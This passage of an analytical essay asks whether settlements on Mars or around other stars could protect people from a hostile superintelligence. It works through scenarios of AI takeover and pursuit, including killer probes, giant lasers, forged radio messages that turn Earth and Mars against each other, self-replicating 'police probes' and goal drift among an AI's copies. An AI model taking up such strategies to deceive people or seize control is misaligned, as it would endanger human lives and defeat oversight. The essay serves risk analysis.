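The settlers would also have to trust a habitat they hadn't built. Suppose robots install 5,000 valves, pumps and door controllers before the first crew lands. If each one takes an hour to check, ten engineers working eight hours a day would need about two months to check them all, and they would depend on those pumps for air while they worked.

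Musk may not think of AI on Mars as a failure. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he thinks humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still worries about its safety. A superintelligence on Mars might preserve some kind of intelligent life, but people who went there to escape AI would be sharing the planet with it.

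### Living without supply ships

Musk's test of whether a settlement could save humanity, as quoted by Firstpost, is whether it would survive "even if the resupply ships from Earth stop coming." An AI that controlled Earth could stop the ships without attacking anyone. It wouldn't need to be hostile to the settlers, because an AI with no interest in Mars would have no reason to keep sending them spare parts.

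A settlement cut off from supplies lasts only until its first essential item runs out. With food for ten years but air filters for three, it would last three years. Mars also leaves much less margin for error than an island does. In Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, Adam Becker explains that the air pressure is so low that saliva would boil off an unprotected astronaut's tongue. The average temperature is about −62°C, and the surface gets about as much radiation as nearby deep space.

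In 2014, Musk told the magazine Aeon that he wanted a million people on Mars to safeguard humanity, as The Week's *Elon Musk wants to put a million people on Mars* reports. Nobody knows how many people a self-sufficient settlement needs, but the number is probably large. Robin Hanson doubts that 100 people could support an industrial society, and his doubt applies more strongly on Mars, where people would depend on industry even for breathable air.

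Musk has estimated that a settlement could become self-sustaining after 10 to 15 launch windows, or about 25 to 30 years, if the cargo grows exponentially, according to Teslarati. That timeline is arithmetically possible but demanding. If 100 people leave in the first window and the number doubles each time, the total passes a million in the fourteenth, about 28 years later. In that window alone, 819,200 people would have to leave, which would take 8,192 ships carrying 100 people each.

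Cargo would be expensive too. Wismayer (2026) writes in *The Mars Delusion* that SpaceX has cut the cost of reaching space from around $54,000 per kilogram in the shuttle era to about $1,500. At that price, launching ten tonnes of equipment for each of a million settlers would cost $15 trillion, not including the cost of getting it from there to Mars.

A commenter on the Oxford post pointed to Antarctica as a much easier test. It has air, water and a shorter supply route, yet no colony there is economically self-supporting. Another commenter argued that even after a nuclear war and a pandemic, Earth would be a paradise compared with Mars. A shelter on Earth could probably protect people from dangers like those just as well, for much less money.

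Musk's plan has a serious timing problem, even if all his forecasts are right. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicts that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. Basenor reports that he now expects a self-sustaining city on Mars to take more than 20 years. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* reports that SpaceX has put the Moon first and plans to resume work towards Mars in five to seven years. If humans lose control in 2036 and the city becomes self-sufficient after 2046, the settlers will depend on Earth for at least ten years after humans have lost control of it.

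### A safeguard that most civilizations reach too late

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks this mismatch might be common throughout the galaxy. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he suggests that civilizations usually develop superintelligent AI before they can live on several planets, and that the AI then destroys them. This could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Under optimistic assumptions, a new civilization that broadcasts by radio appears in the galaxy about once a century. If each lasts only 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any given time.

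Garrett argues that a species on several planets would be safer because those on one planet could survive the loss of another and learn from the mistakes made there. People could also use separate planets to test advanced AI without putting everyone at risk.

Garrett doesn't explain what would stop the AI from following people to another planet. He says that AI would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy even if the trips took a long time, so Mars would seem easy to reach. He also suggests that the same disasters might destroy both the civilization and its AI. If so, people on another planet could survive because no AI would be left to follow them.

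The idea of test planets has a similar weakness, because an AI that escaped from a laboratory on Mars could send itself to Earth over the same link that carries the test results. In an online discussion of Mars and AI, one commenter argued that more settlements would make it more likely that someone built a hostile AI. The settlements would also find it harder to agree on safety rules and enforce them. If ten settlements each had an independent 5% chance of building a hostile AI, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40%.

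### Whether the planets would fall together

How much a Mars settlement protects humanity depends on how likely it is to be lost in the same disaster as Earth. If a disaster has probability p of killing everyone on Earth and, when it does, probability q of also killing everyone on Mars, the chance of extinction is p × q.

If a disaster has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth and it is an asteroid, the chance that it would also kill everyone in a Martian city might be only 1%, assuming the city doesn't need supplies from Earth. The city would then reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1%. If the disaster is an AI that would have a 95% chance of killing the people on Mars too, the chance of extinction falls only to 9.5%. The philosopher Toby Ord takes roughly this view in *The Precipice*, where he calls the risk from unaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets.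 He thinks the risks from war, disease and tyranny are also correlated, but less strongly.

Matthew Rendall disputed Ord's claim, arguing that an AI can't spread by radio unless somebody receives the signal. He said that some groups would go to other planets to get away from Earth, for religious or moral reasons or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. He admitted that some settlers would probably get around such a ban, since even totalitarian governments couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign broadcasts. But he thought that some settlements might protect themselves with superintelligent AIs of their own, and that others might give up modern technology altogether.

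Neither of these would be easy on Mars. Settlers with a superintelligent guard would first have to make sure it was on their side, the problem that people on Earth would have just failed to solve. And settlers can't give up modern technology, because they would suffocate without it.

Rendall's argument works better if there are many settlements, since only a few need to survive. In a discussion of his argument, he imagined ten of them around the solar system. If each has an independent 10% chance of surviving a hostile AI, the chance that at least one does is 65%. But their chances probably wouldn't be independent, because one AI would be attacking them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI can and will find and destroy all ten, and that otherwise each still has an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one survives then falls to about 33%.

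### Probes that need no receiver

A commenter replied to Rendall that an AI could send a killer probe, which would work even if the settlers had no radio. A probe is much easier to send than a colony because it doesn't have to keep anyone alive during the trip. The same commenter noted that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so distance within the solar system wouldn't protect settlers for long.

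The probe could be quite simple. One tonne of metal hitting the ground at ten kilometres per second releases as much energy as 12 tonnes of TNT. In a city where people depend on sealed buildings for air, a few well-aimed hits could do far more harm than they would on Earth.

Mars also lacks the main protection RAND found against nuclear weapons, which is that people on Earth live in many places. A million people in one Martian city would be a single target. They would be much safer in hundreds of separate underground towns, but only if each town could produce its own air and do its own repairs.

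Rendall thought the defenders might still have an advantage, because they could see a probe coming and prepare. A six-month flight would give them plenty of time if they had good telescopes and weapons. But they would have to stop nearly every probe. If an AI with all of Earth's factories sent 200 probes, and the defenders had a 99% chance of destroying each one, they would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all.

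A laser weapon would give no warning, because its beam would arrive as soon as any sign of it did. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that giant lasers could deliver destructive energy across the inner solar system. An infrared laser with a 100-metre mirror would spread to a circle about 2.4 kilometres wide after 100 million kilometres. Heating that circle ten times as strongly as sunlight does near the Earth would take over 60 gigawatts, roughly the output of 60 large nuclear reactors. That is far beyond any existing laser, but an AI that ran the Earth's industry might be able to build one that powerful.

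Rendall also doubted that an AI would attack a settlement that had cut itself off, since it would need a strange set of motives to do so. The commenter answered that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth. If an AI would kill the islanders because it wanted to turn all available matter into computers, it would want the matter on Mars or Pluto too. A Mars settlement might even seem more threatening than a remote island, because anyone who can survive there has rockets and engineers, and perhaps the ability to build a rival AI.

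### AIs that might stay on Earth

Some misaligned AIs would probably leave Mars alone. One participant in the online discussion of Mars and AI suggested that an AI might care only about the Earth, for example because its developers had told it to save the planet. An AI might also care much less about the future than the present. If it gave each year 10% less weight than the one before, it would give a threat 30 years away only about 4% of the weight of the same threat today, and it might never build the probes.

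Another participant objected that an AI might just as well ignore people dressed in green as people on Mars, yet nobody recommends wearing green for safety. An AI that cared about only one thing on Earth would still want to remove anyone who might interfere later. This seems right for a capable AI that plans far ahead, which is the kind people worry about most.

A Mars settlement would help most against an AI that is dangerous but flawed. The same participant accepted that an AI with bugs could design a virus that killed everyone on Earth, but then destroy itself while modifying its own code or fail to organize an attack on Mars. A nuclear war could also leave the AI without rockets. The settlers would then have time, and those who no longer needed supplies from Earth could use it to prepare defences or resettle the Earth.

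Like a shelter or a remote island, a settlement on Mars offers a chance of survival. Its one advantage over them is that a virus in the Earth's air could eventually drift to an island such as Kerguelen, but not to Mars.

### Whether Martians might build a safer AI

A colony might help even if it couldn't protect anyone from a hostile AI. Users of the debating website Arbital discussed the claim that an off-Earth colony would be about as useful against AI as a warm scarf. Most who gave a view agreed, but one disagreed, arguing that a colony might make the first superintelligent AI more likely to be safe.

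In this argument, each settler has paid half a million dollars to get to Mars, and the settlers can design their institutions from scratch. The participant thought such a group would be talented and used to working together on hard problems, so it might coordinate on safety better than researchers on Earth. Given enough time, the first AI able to improve itself might well appear on Mars.

Other users objected that moving to another country on Earth might bring most of the same benefits, and that the people who design advanced AI might not want to go to Mars. Those willing to pay half a million dollars for a dangerous trip might also be unusually inclined to take risks, which may not be desirable in an AI laboratory.

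The participant didn't recommend paying for a colony anyway. They were about 96% confident that there were much better ways to reduce the risk from AI, and about 77% confident that no colony would be well enough established in time to help. The argument also requires AI companies on Earth to wait. They already have the chips, the data and most of the researchers, and a small group on Mars couldn't make them stop.

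### Two planets that don't trust each other

A settlement on Mars could create a new danger if Forrest Landry's argument about a first strike is right. Landry argues that because the two planets can't communicate quickly, their cultures would grow apart and then their technologies would too, until neither planet could be sure what weapons the other had. Each would know that the other might be able to destroy it, and whichever attacked first would have the advantage. A country that starts a large nuclear war on Earth risks a nuclear winter at home, but Earth wouldn't face that risk if it destroyed Mars.

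Critics questioned almost every step of Landry's argument. They noted that letters between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. People on Earth and Mars could watch the same news, study on each other's planet and send weapons inspectors. One planet might also have technology good enough to monitor the other. A defender of Landry replied that small differences would grow over hundreds or thousands of years, and that modern cultures change much faster than old empires did.

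The critics seem right that a delay of minutes doesn't make war inevitable. If telescopes on Earth spot a suspicious launch from Mars, people there can ask about it and have an answer within 44 minutes, while the missile takes months to arrive. The delay matters much more with lasers or other weapons that travel at or near the speed of light, because there would be no time to ask. And if the divergence takes centuries, it has little to do with an AI that might take over within decades.

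However, an AI could create the mistrust much faster. Suppose it controls the radio link between the planets and is trying to eliminate the settlement. It could send Earth's government a fake video of Martian missiles, and send the settlers a fake order from Earth to prepare for war. Neither side could check in person for at least six months. Digital signatures would expose the forgeries only if the AI hadn't stolen the signing keys.

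Settlers who wanted to isolate themselves would have a similar problem, because they would have to decide from radio messages alone whether people still governed Earth, and an AI could imitate every politician, scientist and relative they knew. By the time they had proof, the AI might already be on their computers, but if they cut the link at every alarm, they would lose contact with the engineers on Earth who help them keep the air plant running.

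## Settlements and probes around other stars

Sending a message from Earth to Mars and getting a reply takes at most 44 minutes, but with even the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, it takes about eight and a half years. If people there rebelled against an AI on Earth and won within five years, the AI's first orders in response would arrive more than three years after they had won.

Today's spacecraft can stop and wait for instructions when something unexpected happens. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, point out that a probe at Alpha Centauri couldn't wait like this. It would have to steer itself into orbit, repair its own faults, release smaller probes and decide which should go first.

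Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes by how much their designers leave undecided. An "Explorer" carries out a mission planned in advance, while a "Founder" builds large structures such as habitats from local materials. By their measure, an Explorer's performance falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like its training data. Settlers trying to defeat a probe would do many things its designers hadn't foreseen, so the AI would have to send a probe that could make its own plans.

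Signals take years to travel between stars, so a central AI could not supervise another star system, and its reach would depend on what it sent there. Its fastest option would be to transmit a copy of itself by radio, but, as on Mars, that would require a receiver and a computer able to run the copy. If the settlers lacked either one, the AI would have to send a machine.

### Probes that build copies of themselves

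*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) estimated that a probe with roughly the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes. The computers would make up only 40 tonnes, and most of the rest would be solar cells and radiators to get rid of heat. The estimate assumes that computers keep improving at their earlier pace until 2050.

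The AI could send something much lighter if the probe built what it needed after it arrived. A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, would land on an asteroid, build a factory from the rock and metal there, and make more probes.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how far such probes could spread. They wanted to know why astronomers see no aliens, but their calculation applies equally well to an AI that starts on Earth. They assumed that future engineers will be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so they thought 30 grams was reasonable for a replicator with its own AI and tools. A much more cautious design from 1980 would have weighed 500 tonnes and taken 500 years to copy itself.

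In their plan, machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space. Other machines turn that material into mirrors that orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Each batch takes five years, but growth is exponential, so the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years and do most of the work in the last four. The mirrors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's light.

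The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers or lasers, which fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe coasts for most of the trip and uses a rocket to slow down at the end. The table shows three versions of the plan, with the last column giving the time the swarm needs to collect the energy for all the launches.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe at launch | Farthest galaxies within reach, by today's distance | Number of galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
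|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion version, but the trips themselves would take billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg also thought a second wave of probes, launched on a similar timescale, could reach the stars of our own galaxy. At half the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years.

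The distances in the table follow from relativity and measurements of the universe's expansion, but the machines are engineering conjecture. Nobody has built a 30-gram replicator, and the plan depends heavily on that weight. With the 500-tonne design, collecting the energy would take 938 to 11,400 years.

Slowing down is the hardest part. A fission rocket capable of stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light would weigh about 31 tonnes, roughly a million times as much as its cargo. At the same ratio, Hein's 260-tonne AI would need a craft of about 270 million tonnes. A fusion rocket would reduce that to about 175,000 tonnes. Hein suggested slowing down with magnetic and electric sails, which would save most of the fuel if they worked.

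Armstrong and Sandberg named the rockets and the dust between galaxies as the weakest points of their design. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of a hand grenade. They calculated that about 31 probes would have to leave for each of the farthest galaxies for one to get through, and rounded this up to 40. But the number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or more than 700 trillion.

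In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) doubts that a Dyson swarm could last, because its parts would need constant steering to avoid a chain of collisions. But the AI would need the swarm for only a few hours of launches. Harry also thinks large-scale interstellar travel may be infeasible, partly because people would have to take a working biosphere with them, but this problem affects people fleeing the AI much more than a machine chasing them.

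### Chasing a refuge ship

Suppose a ship of refugees leaves the solar system at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). Fifty years later, when the ship is five light-years away, an AI sends a probe after it at 0.5c. Measured from Earth, the gap shrinks by 0.4 light-years every year, so the probe catches up 12.5 years after its launch, 6.25 light-years from Earth.

The same reasoning works for any speeds. Let the ship travel at speed *v* with a head start of *H* years, and let the probe travel at speed *u*. After the probe has flown for *t* years, it has covered *ut* and the ship has covered *v*(*H* + *t*). The probe catches the ship when these are equal:

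t = vH / (u − v)

The distance from home is *u* times this, or *uvH* / (*u* − *v*). The table uses a head start of 50 years throughout.

| Ship's speed | Probe's speed | Probe's flight time | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.99c | 5.6 years | 5.6 light-years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 12.5 years | 6.25 light-years |
| 0.4c | 0.5c | 200 years | 100 light-years |
| 0.49c | 0.5c | 2,450 years | 1,225 light-years |
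| 0.5c | 0.5c | Never | None |

Doubling the head start only doubles the time the refugees have. Traveling at close to the probe's speed helps far more, because the time they have is divided by the difference between the two speeds, which approaches zero. Even then, the refugees have to keep going. The first ship would reach Proxima Centauri after 42 years, before the AI had launched anything, but if it stopped there, the probe would arrive 16 years later. If the ship were heading for Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years away, the probe would catch it on the way.

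This arithmetic follows from physics, but the speeds each side could reach are conjecture. The AI would probably be faster because its craft could be lighter. Hein estimated that a ship carrying people would need a mass of around 100 tonnes per person, so a ship for 1,000 refugees would weigh 100,000 tonnes. The energy needed to bring that ship to 1% of light speed would bring a 260-tonne probe to about 19%, ignoring the fuel each needs to stop.

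A probe that only had to destroy the ship wouldn't need to slow down. If the probe were travelling at 0.5c and the ship at 0.1c, one kilogram of metal from the probe would hit with the energy of about two million tonnes of TNT. Because light travels faster than the probe, the crew could see the launch almost seven years before a probe at 0.5c arrived, but only about three weeks before one at 0.99c.

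They could use that time to hide. If they turned by one degree without the probe detecting it, ten years later they would be about 1,100 times the Earth-Sun distance from their predicted position. But turning a ship moving that fast means changing its sideways velocity by around 500 kilometres per second, and the exhaust might show where it went. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a group fleeing a dominant power could also send many craft in every direction and hope that the pursuers miss some.

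However, the AI might not have to find the ship if it could reach everywhere the refugees might settle. There are more than 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, which is a lot to search with 260-tonne probes but very few for a system that can launch billions of small ones. Armstrong and Sandberg think a ruling group that wanted to prevent escapes would do best to get everywhere first. Its "police probes" could then stay out of sight and interfere only when somebody broke its rules. Refugees who avoided stars would be harder to find, but they would have to live for generations on the fuel and materials they had brought or could gather from drifting ice and rock.

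### Galaxies that no pursuer can reach

The expansion of the universe offers a way to escape that doesn't depend on hiding. Because the expansion is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away, a limit cosmologists call an event horizon. If refugees got beyond it, no weapon, message or copy of the AI sent after them could reach them.

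Armstrong and Sandberg think some groups could escape by heading for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that the ruling power notices too late. But they would need either a very long head start or nearly the same speed as their pursuers. By the chase formula, which ignores the expansion of the universe, a ship with a 50-year head start stays ahead for ten billion years only if the pursuing probe is no more than about 1.5 metres per second faster, roughly walking pace. Expansion changes the exact figure but not the basic requirement.

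The expansion of the universe would not separate people who stayed within the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their smaller neighbours, all held together by gravity. A commenter on an essay about interstellar travel noted that the Local Group will lose contact with the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. An AI already inside it could still reach everyone else there.

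### More settled stars, more chances of disaster

Spreading out could also help because a disaster at one star might leave people alive at the others. But Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling many stars would make humanity less safe in the long run. Stone worries about disasters that start in one place and spread everywhere, such as self-replicating weapons, a hostile superintelligence, or vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Ord already considers the danger from a hostile superintelligence almost completely correlated across planets.

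As with the ten settlements that might each build a hostile AI, every new system adds another chance of disaster. Suppose there are *N* independent systems, and each has a probability *p* of starting one in any century. The chance of at least one disaster within *t* centuries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Suppose *p* is one in a billion. A single system would have a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster in 10,000 years. With 100 million systems, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 10% in the first century, 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000.

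The formula is sound, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If people got better at preventing these disasters and *p* halved every century, the chance of ever having one would be only about 18%. The systems also might not be independent, since settlers could all follow the same rules or use the same safe AI. The disasters might also be impossible. Stone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being real and has since put the chance that any threat of this kind could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day."

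Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that if people could foresee this problem, they would probably solve it before settling other stars. For example, AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from building anything that could destroy everyone. Another commenter thought a superintelligence would already control all the settled territory by then. Stone answered that the first ship might leave before anyone had built a superintelligence, although a faster ship could later catch up with the settlers and invite them to join the system.

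A monitor that travels with settlers avoids the problem of delay because it can act on the spot. Stone wanted any such system to be impossible to overthrow or avoid, to know every route to disaster and to detect anyone who started down one. He remarked that some of these requirements more or less describe God. Such monitors would best protect people from the disasters Stone describes. But if people got the monitors' goals wrong, or a misaligned AI had sent them, they would also be the best way for an AI to extend its control, because no settler could escape it by moving to another star.

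Finnveden also doubted that attackers would have the advantage in space. To destroy something far away, they have to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the target can move unpredictably. Suppose an attacker fires a laser at a space habitat ten light-years away. The attacker sees the habitat as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat has changed its speed by one metre per second since then, it could be 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. But a planet can't dodge, and an attacking probe can correct its course as it gets closer.

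In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win eventually, because a self-replicating probe could study a defence and redesign itself to defeat it. He now thinks physics probably favours the defender. He has suggested defending a star with a field of debris, which could destroy anything that arrived at close to light speed. The debris would work less well against a self-replicating probe, which has to slow down to land and could do so before reaching the debris.

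A commenter on Stone's essay suggested that a few people could always survive if probes left in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, because the probes would separate at nearly twice that speed and no disaster could reach them all. Another commenter pointed out that speeds don't add this way in relativity. If two probes leave Earth in opposite directions at 0.7c, each moves at about 0.94c relative to the other, so light from one can still catch the other.

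If people leave at 0.99c and vacuum decay starts behind them 100 years later, it reaches them after another 9,900 years, according to the chase formula. A 100-year head start is far too short for them to escape, because they would have to keep fleeing for billions of years, without long stops to build new ships, until the expansion of the universe separated them from the decay.

### Whether an AI's colonies would fight each other

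Stone's arithmetic would also apply to an AI that settled 100 million stars, since any of its copies might turn against the rest. The literature on wars between human colonies gives some idea of what might follow.

In a 2018 Nautilus article, Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argued that we should expect such wars. Much as Landry does for Earth and Mars, Torres expects people on different worlds to grow apart until they fear one another's weapons. Torres thinks their bodies and minds would change as well as their cultures. On Earth, governments and police can keep such conflicts from escalating, but Torres thinks no government could do this across light-years because help would arrive far too late. Threats of retaliation might also fail, because with billions of civilizations nobody could be sure who had attacked.

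Torres drew on the work of Deudney, the political scientist who warned about giant lasers. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of his book *Dark skies*, Deudney expects space to be "extremely offense dominant", meaning that doing damage there is much easier than preventing it. The book's library description says that settlers who learned to move asteroids could use them as bombs millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons. Settlers on Mars could seriously threaten the Earth this way, but settlers around another star hardly could, because an asteroid moving at 30 kilometres per second would need more than 42,000 years to arrive from Proxima Centauri.

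Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objected that Torres treats all distances alike. He argued that delays of minutes or hours are trivial, and that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. This may underestimate the difficulty of controlling settlements around even the nearest stars. An exchange of messages with Proxima would take about four times as long as the slowest one between Amsterdam and Batavia, and the Dutch directors struggled to control their governors.

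Cirkovic's argument about supplies is stronger. An invading fleet would have to bring everything across light-years, while the defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and, if they were losing, destroy anything worth stealing. The invaders could instead take any of billions of undefended stars. He also calculated that a weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) similarly argues that isolation should reduce conflict, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over.

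Cirkovic expects beings that are no longer biological to lose the aggression that evolution gave humans, but two copies of a misaligned AI would still have a reason to fight if their goals required different uses of the same matter. They would probably take empty stars first, though, for the same reason as Cirkovic's invaders.

Fear could still cause a war between copies that didn't want one. Suppose two of them are ten light-years apart, and one sees the other building a launcher. If it asks what the launcher is for, it has to wait 20 years for the answer. If the other copy fires a missile at 0.99c, the light from the launch arrives only 37 days before the missile. A copy that suspected its neighbour's goals had drifted might strike first, unless it could dodge an attack or was sure it could survive one.

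How the AI spread would affect how likely its goals were to change. If it crossed the galaxy in short hops, with each colony building the next, there might be 10,000 generations between the first colony and the last. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of changing the goal, the last colony would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of still having the original. Armstrong and Sandberg note that their plan needs only about two generations to reach every star, because the probes go straight to their targets. At the same 0.1% rate, the goal would have a 99.8% chance of lasting through both generations. The copies could still change after they arrived, though, and they might have billions of years to do so.

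An AI that feared its own copies might choose not to spread to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason it might spread anyway. If it expected anyone else, including refugees, to settle the galaxy and use the resources there against it, settling first would be safer and would take few of its own resources. Both this argument and the hope that an AI would ignore a single ship rest on guesses about its motives.

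A misaligned AI could also avoid creating rivals by sending simple weapons that can't learn or make long-term plans. Such weapons could destroy a settlement but not govern it, and refugees who worked out how the weapons chose targets might be able to hide from them.
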